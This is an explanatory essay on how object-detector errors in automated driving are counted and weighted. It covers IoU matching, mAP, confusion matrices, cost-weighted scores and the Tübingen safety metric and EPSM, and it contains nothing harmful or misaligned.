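# Whether one number can summarise the safety of an object detector in automated driving

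## What a detector gets wrong and how its errors are counted

An automated vehicle relies on software called an object detector to find the objects around it in data from cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). The detector gives each object a class, a position and a confidence. Another program, the planner, uses the detector's output to choose the car's path and speed. Researchers grade detectors on recorded drives in which human annotators have marked the objects, and they usually summarise the accuracy in one number.

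An ordinary count of a detector's errors records one miss if it fails to report a parked car far behind the vehicle, and also one miss if it fails to report a pedestrian crossing the road ahead. Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Risk Ranked Recall* with a street scene of four vehicles, two near and two far. A detector that finds any two of them gets the same score, whichever two it finds. They also worked out which objects in 24 sequences of recorded driving could, in the worst case, have collided with the car before it braked to a stop. Only 952 of the 27,973 labelled objects, about 3.4 per cent, could have done so. By that model, nearly all the objects in an ordinary count posed no danger at the time.

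Several groups have proposed safety scores as an alternative to mean average precision, the standard accuracy figure. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues proposed a recent one in *EPSM* (2025). The question here is whether any single number can express how safe a detector's output is, and which decisions could rest on it. Much of the answer depends on how people count the detector's errors.

### Matching boxes to objects

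For each object it finds, the detector draws a box, flat on a camera image or three-dimensional in space, and attaches a class and a confidence. Engineers set a threshold and discard every box whose confidence falls below it. An evaluation program then compares the remaining boxes with the annotators' boxes and decides which belong together. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume that two boxes share divided by what they cover together:

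IoU = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|

Here D is the detected box and G is the box drawn by annotators (the ground truth). Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Most evaluations set the threshold for a match at 0.5 or 0.7.

A car seen from above might fill a rectangle of 4 metres by 2. If the detector places a box of the right size 1 metre too far forward, the two boxes share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6. This counts as a correct detection under the 0.5 rule but an error under the 0.7 rule. The same 1-metre error on a pedestrian, whose footprint is perhaps half a metre across, leaves no overlap.

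Partly for that reason, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a large dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore with its own benchmark, replaced overlap with the distance between centres. Its program matches a box to an object of the same class if their centres are close enough on the ground, using limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres in turn. Researchers still use this rule, which separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains.

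### Precision, recall and mean average precision

A matched box is a true positive (TP). A miss, or false negative (FN), is a real object that the detector did not report; a false alarm, or false positive (FP), is a reported object that does not exist. In practice the program records a miss for every labelled object without a match and a false alarm for every box without one, which is not quite the same thing. Two ratios follow from the counts:

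Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. With a lower confidence threshold, the detector reports more objects, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

Average precision (AP) covers the whole range of thresholds by taking the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class of object. For example, a detector might find three of four pedestrians, with boxes that are, from most to least confident, a hit, a hit, a false alarm and a hit. Each hit adds 0.25 to recall, and precision at the three hits is 1, 1 and 0.75, so AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 0.69. AP would be the same whether the missed pedestrian was in front of the car or on a distant pavement.

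Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these figures over all classes, and in nuScenes over the four distance limits as well. Because the program computes AP separately for each class, a miss lowers mAP more when the test data contain few objects of that class. A nuScenes frame has on average 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians, so strictly, missing the pedestrian lowers mAP more than missing the parked car. This extra weight comes from rarity in the data and is unrelated to danger, so any other rare class gets it too.

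An average over classes can also cover a great deal. Caesar and colleagues compared PointPillars, a detector that uses only lidar, with MonoDIS, which uses only cameras:

| Average precision (%) | PointPillars | MonoDIS |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 68.4 | 47.8 |
| Pedestrians | 59.7 | 37.0 |
| Traffic cones | 30.8 | 48.7 |
| Bicycles | 1.1 | 24.5 |
| mAP over all ten classes | 30.5 | 30.4 |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would think the two detectors equal and would not learn that the lidar detector hardly finds bicycles. Their scores do differ on the benchmark's headline figure, the nuScenes detection score, with 45.3 per cent for PointPillars and 38.4 per cent for the other detector. Half of that score is mAP, and the other half reflects how accurately the matched boxes give position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as sitting or standing. The designers chose that split rather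 than deriving it from a measurement.

mAP is calculated across all confidence thresholds, but engineers must choose one for a car in service. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) therefore also counts hits, misses and false alarms at a confidence of at least 0.3 and a match within 2 metres. It treats recall as more critical than precision for pedestrians and cyclists, because missing one is more serious than a false alarm.

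### The confusion matrix

Unlike these figures, a confusion matrix shows what the detector took an object for. It is a table of how often the detector reported each true class as each other class, with "background" meaning no object. The counts below are invented.

| True class | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as cyclist | Reported as car | Background (not reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 90 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
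| Cyclist | 8 | 36 | 1 | 5 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 380 | 19 |
| Background (no object) | 7 | 2 | 21 | – |

The diagonal holds the correct reports. The last column holds the 30 misses, and the bottom row holds the 30 false alarms. The other cells hold 14 objects that the detector found but put in the wrong class. For pedestrians, recall is 90 out of 100, and precision is 90 out of the 105 reports in the pedestrian column, or 0.86. The bottom-right cell is empty because nobody can count the places on an empty road where the detector rightly reported nothing.

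Many publications report proportions instead of counts, and their meaning depends on the denominator. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide by the number of objects in the true class, so each entry is the probability that an object of that class receives a given label. Their example has three classes: a pedestrian on the pavement, some other object, and an empty pavement. "Empty" serves as the background class, and because the software always looks at one spot, they can also fill in the corner cell, where background is labelled as background.

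The same entry in a confusion matrix can be read in two ways. *YOLO-APD* (2025), which presents a camera detector for pedestrians and other road objects, reports 52 per cent in the cell for true background and predicted "vehicle", and interprets this as the share of reported vehicles that were not there. If the entries are shares of the true class, as in Badithela and colleagues' definition, then 52 per cent of all false alarms were labelled "vehicle", and the figure does not show how many of the reported vehicles were real.

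Badithela and colleagues also caution against raising recall without regard to false alarms. In their example, the car must stop for a pedestrian and must not stop when there is none, so a false alarm also breaks the requirements.

### Choices that come before any safety weight

A safety score usually starts from counts like these and gives some errors more weight than others. The counts depend on decisions that are rarely reported with the score. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists these decisions, and several of them can turn a success into a failure even if the detector stays the same.

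One of his cases is a truck of which the detector reports only the rear end. If the truck is 12 metres long and the box covers the last 5, the IoU is 0.42 and the centres lie 3.5 metres apart, so the box fails both the 0.5 IoU threshold and a 2-metre limit on centre distance. The program records a miss for the truck and a false alarm for the box, although a car driving behind the truck needs only the position of the rear end, which the box gives. Under a 4-metre limit, the same box is a hit. Camera-only detectors have a similar problem because they measure depth poorly. Overlap matching can count a reasonable box as a false alarm, so *LET-3D-AP* (2022) proposes a measure that tolerates errors in distance.

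The matching rule can change which detector ranks first. Nguyen, Rezatofighi and colleagues (2020), in *How Trustworthy are Performance Evaluations for Basic Vision Tasks?*, describe four detectors applied to a scene with five people. Detector A finds four people with an IoU of 0.8 each, and B finds four with 0.55. C finds one person perfectly. D finds all five, but with an IoU of only 0.3. At the usual threshold of 0.5, which they call "rather arbitrary", A and B tie and D is last. C is best if the threshold is just above 0.8, and D is best if it is just below 0.3. For a car that only has to stop in time, D may well be the best choice, since it is the only one that finds everyone. The ranking also changed on real data when nuScenes switched from overlap to centre distance, which put MonoDIS ahead of both lidar detectors in the comparison on bicycles.

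Bansal and colleagues chose a rule with collisions in mind. They count an object as detected if the detected box covers at least 80 per cent of the true box. They ignore the object's class, reasoning that a car should avoid any obstacle. The drawback is that an oversized box passes easily.

Hoss points out that an evaluator can count a class error, such as a pedestrian reported as a cyclist, either as a hit with the wrong label or as both a missed pedestrian and a falsely reported cyclist. Benchmarks that match only within a class, such as nuScenes, count it as a miss and a false alarm. In the table above, this turns the 14 class errors into 14 more misses and 14 more false alarms, raising each total from 30 to 44. It also loses the record of which class was mistaken for which. TIDE, an analysis tool that *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) reviews, makes finer distinctions, counting wrong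 classes, poor placement, duplicate boxes and outright misses separately.

The error count also depends on which objects the evaluator includes. An evaluator might exclude everything more than 20 metres from the road, but Hoss notes that a pedestrian that far away may be running towards the junction. An undetected cyclist hidden behind a truck may count as a miss or may be left out of the test. Caesar and colleagues labelled 23 classes but merged similar ones and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Their benchmark therefore excludes wheelchairs, strollers, animals and debris, and does not penalise a detector that never finds a wheelchair. Weighting the errors by safety afterwards cannot correct this, because the count never included those objects.

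If the evaluator gives the detector's output the timestamp of the sensor data, the result ignores computing time, and a pedestrian whom the detector reported too late counts the same as one it reported at once. Hoss observes that a true positive can still be unsafe if the detector gets the object's speed wrong, and that a miss or a false alarm can be harmless if it is far enough away.

### Terms for danger

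Error counts do not show how dangerous each error is. Describing that requires two more terms. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be if the error led to a collision. *Criticality* is how necessary it is to perceive an object at a given moment to avoid a dangerous situation. Gamerdinger and colleagues contrast a pedestrian crossing in front of the car with a vehicle 50 metres behind it that is driving the other way. Severity can be high while criticality is low, as with a pedestrian on a distant pavement.

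*Exposure* is how often the vehicle meets a given kind of object or situation in service. Test data are a poor guide to exposure. Caesar and colleagues picked their 1,000 scenes by hand to capture dense traffic, rare classes and risky behaviour, which makes the test demanding but distorts how often these appear. *Operating conditions* are the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic in which the vehicle drives. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for.

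### Ranking, development and release

Detector scores have three uses, each with different requirements. One is ranking detectors, for which a score only has to put them in the right order on the same data under the same rules. The ordinary measures are largely adequate for this. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) acknowledges that these measures rank detectors well by how accurately they locate objects on average, but objects that the measures treat many kinds of error alike, regardless of how dangerous each is.

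A developer needs to know what to fix, and a total is of little help unless its parts are also reported. The detector's trouble with bicycles is clear from the row for bicycles but not from the mAP of 30.5 per cent.

Before a vehicle is released onto public roads, somebody has to judge whether its detector is good enough for the conditions in which the car will drive. Ranking first among ten detectors does not settle that, since all ten may be unfit. Hoss accepts that early research can leave many of its counting rules unwritten, but he does not accept this for tests meant to support a release. As an example of counts being used in such decisions, he cites SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians. Its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) includes requirements on hits, misses and false alarms.

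A number can therefore be useful for deciding whether to release a detector but not for ranking detectors, or the reverse. For example, a rule that a detector must not miss any pedestrian within the car's stopping distance could justifiably block a release, but it cannot rank two detectors that both satisfy it.

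## The case for a score built from weighted class confusions

A confusion matrix already sorts a detector's errors by kind. The most direct way to turn it into a safety score is to give each kind of error a weight for its danger, multiply, and add up the results. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, proposed such a weighted confusion score for automated driving. It is one of eight metrics they offer for judging neural networks, the trained programs at the core of most modern object detectors. They point out that taking a pedestrian for a tree is worse than taking a tree for a pedestrian. Their table rates six confusions, with more plus signs for greater danger:

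| True class | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as vehicle | Background (not reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | – | ++ | ++++ |
| Vehicle | + | – | +++ |
| Background (no object) | + | + | – |

A missed pedestrian or cyclist gets the highest penalty because pedestrians have no protection and the error can easily threaten a life. A missed vehicle gets the next highest. Reporting a pedestrian as a vehicle gets only two plus signs, perhaps because the planner still receives a detection of an object there. False alarms get one plus sign.

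Cheng and colleagues use plus signs to rank the errors, but they don't give the plus signs numerical values or provide a formula. They write that weighting errors is standard practice in machine learning and that the special part is how to determine the weights. To turn the ranking into a score, somebody has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed pedestrian.

### The formula for expected cost

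Statistics textbooks have long had a formula for this, the expected cost, which Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends over most of the usual accuracy figures:

Expected cost = Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢ × Rᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ

The sum runs over every true class i and every reported class j. Pᵢ is the exposure, here the share of all objects that belong to class i. Rᵢⱼ is the confusion probability, the share of objects of class i that the detector reports as class j. The weight cᵢⱼ measures how bad that confusion is and is normally zero for a correct report. Ferrer advises setting the weights with experts in the task.

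Keeping exposure separate lets engineers measure the confusion probabilities on the test data and then put in the exposure they expect on the road. Suppose the test data contain 500 pedestrians and 2,000 vehicles, and the detector misses 10 of the pedestrians, or 2 per cent. With a weight of 4, these misses add 40 to the total. If the car will meet only 100 pedestrians for every 2,000 vehicles, the 2 per cent miss rate gives two misses, which add 8 at the same weight. This assumes that the detector misses the same share of pedestrians on the road as in the test data.

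The probability and weight of each confusion also need separate estimates, because the most likely confusions are often fairly harmless. *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, 2021) ranked the 1,806 possible confusions among 43 traffic signs by how similar the two signs were to a trained network. Of the network's 388 errors on 10,000 test images, 284 were in the most similar quarter of the list and only one was in the least similar quarter. Most misclassified warning signs were classified as other warning signs. Such a ranking helps predict which errors will occur, but it doesn't measure the harm they would do.

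The formula was made for programs that sort given items into classes, so it does not quite fit a detector. The background row of a detector's confusion matrix has no total, so "background" has no exposure and a false alarm has no probability in the formula's sense. An evaluator can instead count every kind of error per kilometre or per frame and multiply those rates by the weights. If two detectors run on the same recording, the raw counts are enough to compare them.

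### Two detectors scored

The simplest assumption is that each plus sign is worth one point. The counts below are invented, and both detectors ran on the same data.

| Error | Weight | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian reported as background | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Vehicle reported as background | 3 | 20 | 50 |
| Pedestrian reported as vehicle | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Background reported as pedestrian | 1 | 100 | 60 |
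| Total errors | | 140 | 144 |
| Weighted confusion score | | 220 | 286 |

The two detectors have nearly equal raw totals. A's weighted score is 23 per cent lower, which makes A look clearly safer, although it misses ten pedestrians and B misses only four. B scores worse mainly because its 50 missed vehicles contribute 150 of its 286 points, and other weights reverse the ranking.

A developer can use the parts of the sum to decide what to improve. Nearly half of A's score comes from false alarms, and more than half of B's comes from missed vehicles, so the two teams should work on different problems.

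The total is much less informative about whether either detector is good enough. A score of 220 has no unit, and doubling all the weights would double it without changing the detector. To fix this, Ferrer divides the expected cost by that of the best system that ignores its input and always gives the same answer. For a detector, the natural equivalent is one that never reports anything. With 500 pedestrians and 2,000 vehicles in the data, it would score 500 × 4 + 2,000 × 3 = 8,000. A's score is 2.8 per cent of that, and B's is 3.6 per cent. These percentages are easier to interpret than the raw totals, but being much better than a detector that reports nothing is a very low standard for release.

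### Equal weights are weights too

Anyone who compares detectors uses weights, whether or not they write them down. This is the best reply to the objection that the weights are somebody's opinion. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* explains that the error rate is the average weight when every error has a weight of one and every correct answer has a weight of zero. People who rank detectors by error rate therefore treat a missed pedestrian as no worse than a false alarm, which few of them would defend.

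More refined accuracy measures also contain weights. Ferrer shows that the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the classes, weights each error in inverse proportion to how common the true class is. The popular F-score combines precision and recall, and its parameter β makes a miss count β² times as much as a false alarm. The usual choice of β = 1 weights them equally, while β = 2 makes one miss count as much as four false alarms.

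*The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) applies the argument to what a car perceives. A network normally reports the class to which it assigns the highest probability. The paper shows that this rule is best only if all confusions are equally serious, so engineers who adopt it have already decided how serious it is to overlook a person. Chan and colleagues think this decision is partly ethical and that people should make it openly.

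Choosing between detectors has the same consequence. The difference between A and B comes down to a trade: A makes 6 more pedestrian misses and 40 more false alarms, while B takes 20 more pedestrians for vehicles and misses 30 more vehicles. Whoever picks A on safety grounds accepts that

6 × c(missed pedestrian) + 40 × c(false alarm) ≤ 20 × c(pedestrian as vehicle) + 30 × c(missed vehicle)

With the weights above, the left side is 64 and the right side 130. One such choice between detectors only narrows the range of possible weights, but each further choice narrows it more. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices under risk meet a few consistency conditions acts as if minimising an expected loss. By this argument, a company that rejects all weights will either choose inconsistently or follow weights that nobody has examined.

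The argument is strong, but it shows only that consistent choices imply some set of costs, not which costs are right. One of the theorem's conditions also rules out absolute priorities, such as never accepting one more missed pedestrian, however many false alarms that would prevent. Chan and colleagues note that some schools of ethics refuse to weigh lives at all. The theorem is about outcomes, such as injuries, whereas a confusion is only a possible cause of one. A weight for "pedestrian reported as background" must therefore represent the average harm of all such errors, from the harmless to the fatal.

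### Using the weights inside the detector

The same weights can change what a network reports. Instead of the most probable class, it reports the class with the lowest expected cost. For each possible report j, the program adds up p(i) × cᵢⱼ over all classes i, where p(i) is the probability that the network gives to class i. Suppose a network sees a faint shape at dusk and gives a probability of 0.3 to a pedestrian, 0.1 to a vehicle and 0.6 to background. With the weights from the table:

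| Report | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.7 |
| Vehicle | 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 | 1.2 |
| Background | 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 | 1.5 |

If a missed pedestrian is weighted four times as heavily as a false alarm, the network reports a pedestrian even when it assigns an empty road twice the probability. If pedestrian and background are the only possible classes, it reports a pedestrian whenever the probability of one exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. This works as intended only if the probabilities are realistic, so that about 30 in 100 shapes assigned a pedestrian probability of 0.3 are pedestrians.

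Chan and colleagues tested how much the choice of costs matters. They used a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene, and they changed only the cost matrix, not the network. Under their "altruistic" matrix, taking a person for road costs 1,000 and taking road for a person costs 1. Their "egoistic" matrix protects the people in the car: taking a person for road costs only 10, but taking a building or another fixed obstacle for road costs 1,000. The results for pixels showing people, in the area straight ahead of the car, were:

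| Cost matrix | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| Equal costs | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| Egoistic | 70.1% | 93.9% |

With the altruistic costs, the network missed almost no part of any person, but nearly 60 per cent of the pixels it labelled as a person showed something else. A car that braked for all of them would be hard to use, so Badithela and colleagues' warning about raising recall regardless of false alarms applies here. Chan and colleagues made up both cost matrices for the experiment, and they measured pixels rather than objects. Most of what the network missed with the egoistic costs was small parts of people who were partly hidden. Still, recall ranged from 70 to almost 100 per cent depending on the costs, so a detector's apparent safety can depend heavily on a setting that engineers can change without retraining.

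The counts for A and B depend on where each team set its confidence threshold. A lower threshold might let B detect some of the 50 vehicles it missed, but it would also produce more false alarms. Ferrer points out that tuning the threshold can reduce the expected cost of an existing system. A fair ranking would first tune both detectors' thresholds to the same weights, because otherwise a difference in score may only reflect where the thresholds were set.

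Developers can also build the weights into training. A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are, and Cheng and colleagues suggest a higher loss for mistaking a pedestrian for background. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the network gives the correct class. If it gives 0.6 to "car" and the object is a car, the loss is the same whether the other 0.4 went to "bus" or to "road". *Reinforced Wasserstein Training for Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on how severe each confusion is, so probability wrongly given to "road" raises the loss more than probability given to "bus". The severities come from experience with the task or from training in a driving simulator. A related paper, *Importance-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Self-Driving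 with Discrete Wasserstein Training* (2020), treats the older practice of giving whole classes more importance as a special case of this method.

### Counting only the dangerous confusions

One way to avoid arguing over weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 is to allow only two weights. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) did this in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of memory faults, such as a stray particle flipping a bit in the computer that runs the network. They sorted 11 object classes from traffic-camera images into three groups: vulnerable road users, other road users and background. An error counts as critical if the network reports a class from a less vulnerable group, such as "car" or "background" for a pedestrian. All other errors count as zero, on the reasoning that the vehicle would behave similarly or more cautiously.

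The researchers took 1,100 images that the network had classified correctly and injected faults into the network while it classified them again. Faults in its stored parameters most often changed its output to "car", which was usually harmless under the rule. Faults in its intermediate results most often changed the output to "background", which is always critical. An ordinary error count would not have shown this difference. The researchers also tested safeguards that reset abnormally large values inside the network, and critical errors fell roughly in proportion to all errors. This was worth checking because a safeguard could in principle remove only the harmless errors.

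Under this rule detector A scores 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 and detector B scores 4 + 30 + 50 = 84, so A is again ahead. The rule is easy to explain and apply, but it is still a fairly extreme choice of weights. It counts a missed car as equal to a missed pedestrian and ignores false alarms, so a detector that reported a pedestrian at every point of every image would get a perfect score. Geissler and colleagues wanted to see whether faults make a given network's errors more dangerous, and the rule suits that purpose much better than it would suit comparing detectors.

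### Later uses

Cheng and colleagues' table seems to have had little direct use. In *nn-dependability-kit*, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) built some of the eight metrics into a toolkit for developers, but weighted confusion is not among those they describe. In *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020) used the toolkit on a system that detects pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. The table would have suited that task well, but they instead measured neuron activity and sensitivity to image noise.

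Weighting of this kind is in use. For example, *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) presents a program that predicts failures of a mobile robot, with weights of 1 for straying off the path, 5 for a near miss and 25 for a collision. The paper describes these weights as engineering judgement and also tests other ratios.

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) use a score for traffic signs that is closer to the 2018 proposal. They rate every possible confusion between signs as level 0 (no safety risk), level 1 (minor effects) or level 2 (a possible serious accident), with weights of 0, 1 and 10. To get a risk score, they multiply each confusion's weight by its share of all test images and add up the results. The safety score is 1 / (1 + risk score). For example,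 11 level 2 errors and 24 level 1 errors in 6,315 images give a risk score of (11 × 10 + 24) / 6,315, or 0.021, and a safety score of 97.9 per cent.

Gao and colleagues let three networks vote on each sign and compared ways of deciding how much each vote counts. They also tested single networks on images that they had altered slightly to mislead them. In two of their comparisons, accuracy and the safety score disagree:

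| | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes set from the networks' risk scores | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 97.92% |
| Votes set by ChatGPT | 98.50% | 13 | 42 | 97.35% |
| VGG16 alone, altered images | 56.77% | 195 | 1,522 | 64.52% |
| EfficientNetB0 alone, altered images | 55.47% | 118 | 1,497 | 70.23% |

The first pair is weak evidence, because a difference of two severe errors could easily be chance. The second pair is more convincing. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have picked VGG16, which recognised slightly more signs than EfficientNetB0 but made 77 more severe errors, the kind that Gao and colleagues consider dangerous.

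That conclusion depends on their ratings, some of which are hard to accept. They rate a stop sign read as "go right" at level 0, although a car that makes this error might drive through the junction without stopping. A set of 43 signs requires 1,806 such ratings to get right, compared with six in Cheng and colleagues' table.

All these scores also give every error of the same kind the same weight. A missed pedestrian counts 4 whether she is stepping into the road ahead or is on a distant pavement. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises average precision for ignoring an object's type and speed. Class weights account only for type, so Gamerdinger and colleagues also consider speed and age when they rate how severe a collision would be.

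## The case for a score that also weighs distance, speed and injury

A group at the University of Tübingen has proposed two scores that weigh distance, speed and likely injury as well as the object's class. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) described the first in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a 2020 conference paper that they posted online in December 2025. The group posted the second, EPSM, the same month.

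### Reasons for a single value

Volk and colleagues wanted to compare perception systems easily across different roads and weather, and concluded that they needed a single value in a fixed range. They started from four established figures, two for detection and two for tracking (following an object from one frame to the next), but objected that nobody can evaluate four results quickly. A team that tests ten detectors in twenty scenes gets 800 figures if it reports four per test and 200 if it reports one. With four per test, the team also has to agree on which figures matter more before it can rank the detectors.

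Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) similarly write in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* that, to be useful in practice, such measures must lie in a defined range and be summarised by one overall figure. Their own proposal, however, keeps two numbers.

A detector can also score well on precision and recall and still be dangerous. Volk and colleagues cite a fatal crash that the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated in 2018, in which the self-driving software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. They argue that evaluations should have given more weight to how vulnerable other road users are and how consistent the detections are over time. These factors have to be considered alongside precision and recall. If a published formula combines them, anyone can check how it does so, which is harder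 when an engineer judges them from a table.

### The Tübingen safety metric step by step

The calculation begins with the quality of the detections, for which it uses two figures:

MODA = 1 − (misses + false alarms) / real objects

MODP = average IoU of the matched boxes

The detection score is the mean of the two figures. If a detector finds 8 of 10 objects with an average IoU of 0.8 and no false alarms, both figures are 0.8, and so is the detection score. The tracking score is the mean of a similar pair. The first figure also falls when the tracker mixes up the identities of two objects. The second is based on the average position error, and is 1 for errors below 0.8 metres, about one step for a pedestrian, and 0 for errors above 2.5 metres.

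Boxes near the car have to fit better than distant ones. The program multiplies each IoU by a factor that depends on how much of the object the box covers and how far away the object is. If a box's coverage score is 0.5, the factor is 0.5 right beside the car and 0.75 at the edge of the test range.

The program then identifies missed objects that could lead to a collision. It calculates how long the car needs to brake to a stop, given its speed and the weather, and adds 10 per cent. At 50 km/h, with braking at 7 m/s², this is about 2.2 seconds. For that period it predicts the positions of the car and of every real object. If the detector has missed an object that comes closer than a safety distance, the program marks that object as safety-critical. The distances come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for how much room a car must leave ahead, to the side and for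 oncoming traffic. Volk and colleagues deliberately ignore traffic lights because a driver might not stop at a red one, so a missed car that is supposed to stop there counts too.

For each of these objects the program estimates the speed of impact, which depends on whether the collision would be head-on, rear-end, side-on or diagonal. It also considers whether the other road user has a crumple zone. The result is one of four factors, based on the categories that German police use for accidents:

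| Likely effect of the collision | Factor | A quality score of 0.8 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probable death | 0 | 0 |

If a frame contains several safety-critical missed objects, only the lowest factor counts. Volk and colleagues justify the two ends of the scale by arguing that a probable death is unacceptable and that a harmless collision is still worse than none. The two middle values come simply from dividing the range into four levels.

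Another factor depends on how long the detector takes to report an object that has come within the safety distance. An average delay of up to 0.1 seconds does not lower the score, and an average delay longer than the braking time reduces it to 0. Delays above the mean count double. However, if the detector reports an object before it comes that close, the delay is negative and can cancel out a late detection. If the detector reports one car 2 seconds early and another 1 second late, the sum is −2 + 2 × 1 = 0, so the late detection does not lower the score.

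The last step is a weighted sum of the detection score S_D and the tracking score S_T, after both factors have reduced them:

S = w_D × S_D + w_T × S_T

The user chooses the weights w_D and w_T, which must add up to 1. S lies between 0 and 1 but is not a percentage of anything, so Volk and colleagues added five verbal grades to make it easier to interpret. The group renamed most of them for EPSM:

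| Score | Grade in 2020 | Grade in EPSM | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Insufficient | Insufficient | High risk of a fatality |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Bad | Very bad | Risk of serious injury |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Good | Bad | Low probability of minor injuries |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Very good | Good | Low risk of material damage |
| 0.8 to 1 | Excellent | Very good | High probability of a safe state |

A score of 0.5 was rated "good" in 2020 but is rated "bad" in EPSM, although the description of the risk is the same. Readers can also easily mistake these grades for a verdict on the whole vehicle. Volk and colleagues state that their score does not guarantee the safety of an autonomous system, because it covers only perception, while prediction and planning are equally important.

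### A missed cyclist and a motorway

Volk and colleagues use a street scene from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, to show what precision and recall leave out. The detector finds five of the nine objects and reports nothing that isn't there, so precision is 100 per cent and recall is 55.6 per cent. One of the four objects it misses is a cyclist whom the car could hit hard enough to kill, so the collision factor and the final score are both 0.

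Volk and colleagues raised the recorded speeds in this scene until a collision became possible, so it is not quite a real near miss. It still illustrates their point well, because precision and recall would not change if the fourth miss were a parked car instead of the cyclist. But a detector that found eight objects and missed only the cyclist would score 0, and so would one that found nothing. A score of 0 may be a good reason to refuse a release, but it is useless for ranking the two detectors.

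They also compared three camera detectors on KITTI and in three simulated scenes, with the weight for tracking set to 0:

| Scene | RRC recall | RRC score | YOLOv3 recall | YOLOv3 score | Faster-RCNN recall | Faster-RCNN score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Motorway | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Crossing | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
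| Country road | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

All three detectors date from 2018 or earlier, so the table is useful only for seeing how the score behaves. The safety score mostly followed mAP, but on the motorway it reversed the order of two detectors. RRC scored higher than YOLOv3 there, although it found only 4 per cent of the objects and YOLOv3 found 23 per cent. Volk and colleagues explain that RRC found the fewest objects overall but the most that mattered for a collision, while the objects YOLOv3 found were less relevant or less precisely located.

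If that is right, the score worked as they designed it to. But they do not report how many relevant objects each detector found, so RRC's lead could have another cause. Half of the quality score is the average IoU of the matched boxes, which misses do not lower. The other half is MODA, which was about 0.04 for RRC and 0.18 for YOLOv3, judging by the published precision and recall. That difference gives YOLOv3 an advantage of only 0.07 in the quality score. RRC could cancel it with an average IoU about 0.14 higher on the few objects it found, even if none of them were relevant. Both detectors got the lowest grade, so the reversal would not affect a decision on release.

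RRC scores 0.79 on the country road with a recall of 0.14, which looks even stranger but is easier to defend. The scene contains only two objects, and one is so far away that hardly any detector found it. That object never comes within the safety distance, so missing it does not reduce the collision factor.

The weighted sum caused a different problem when Volk and colleagues tested a system that detects and tracks objects in three dimensions. It hid poor detection on the country road, where the system scored 0.32 ("bad") for detection and 0.83 ("excellent") for tracking. With equal weights, the total was 0.58 ("good").

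### EPSM

Gamerdinger and colleagues removed tracking from EPSM because tracking depends heavily on detection. They also dropped the time factor, which they found overlapped with the collision factor. They no longer use RSS to identify relevant objects because it had not worked well enough in dangerous situations. The new object score is criticality multiplied by severity, and the scores are summed in a way that emphasises the worst objects.

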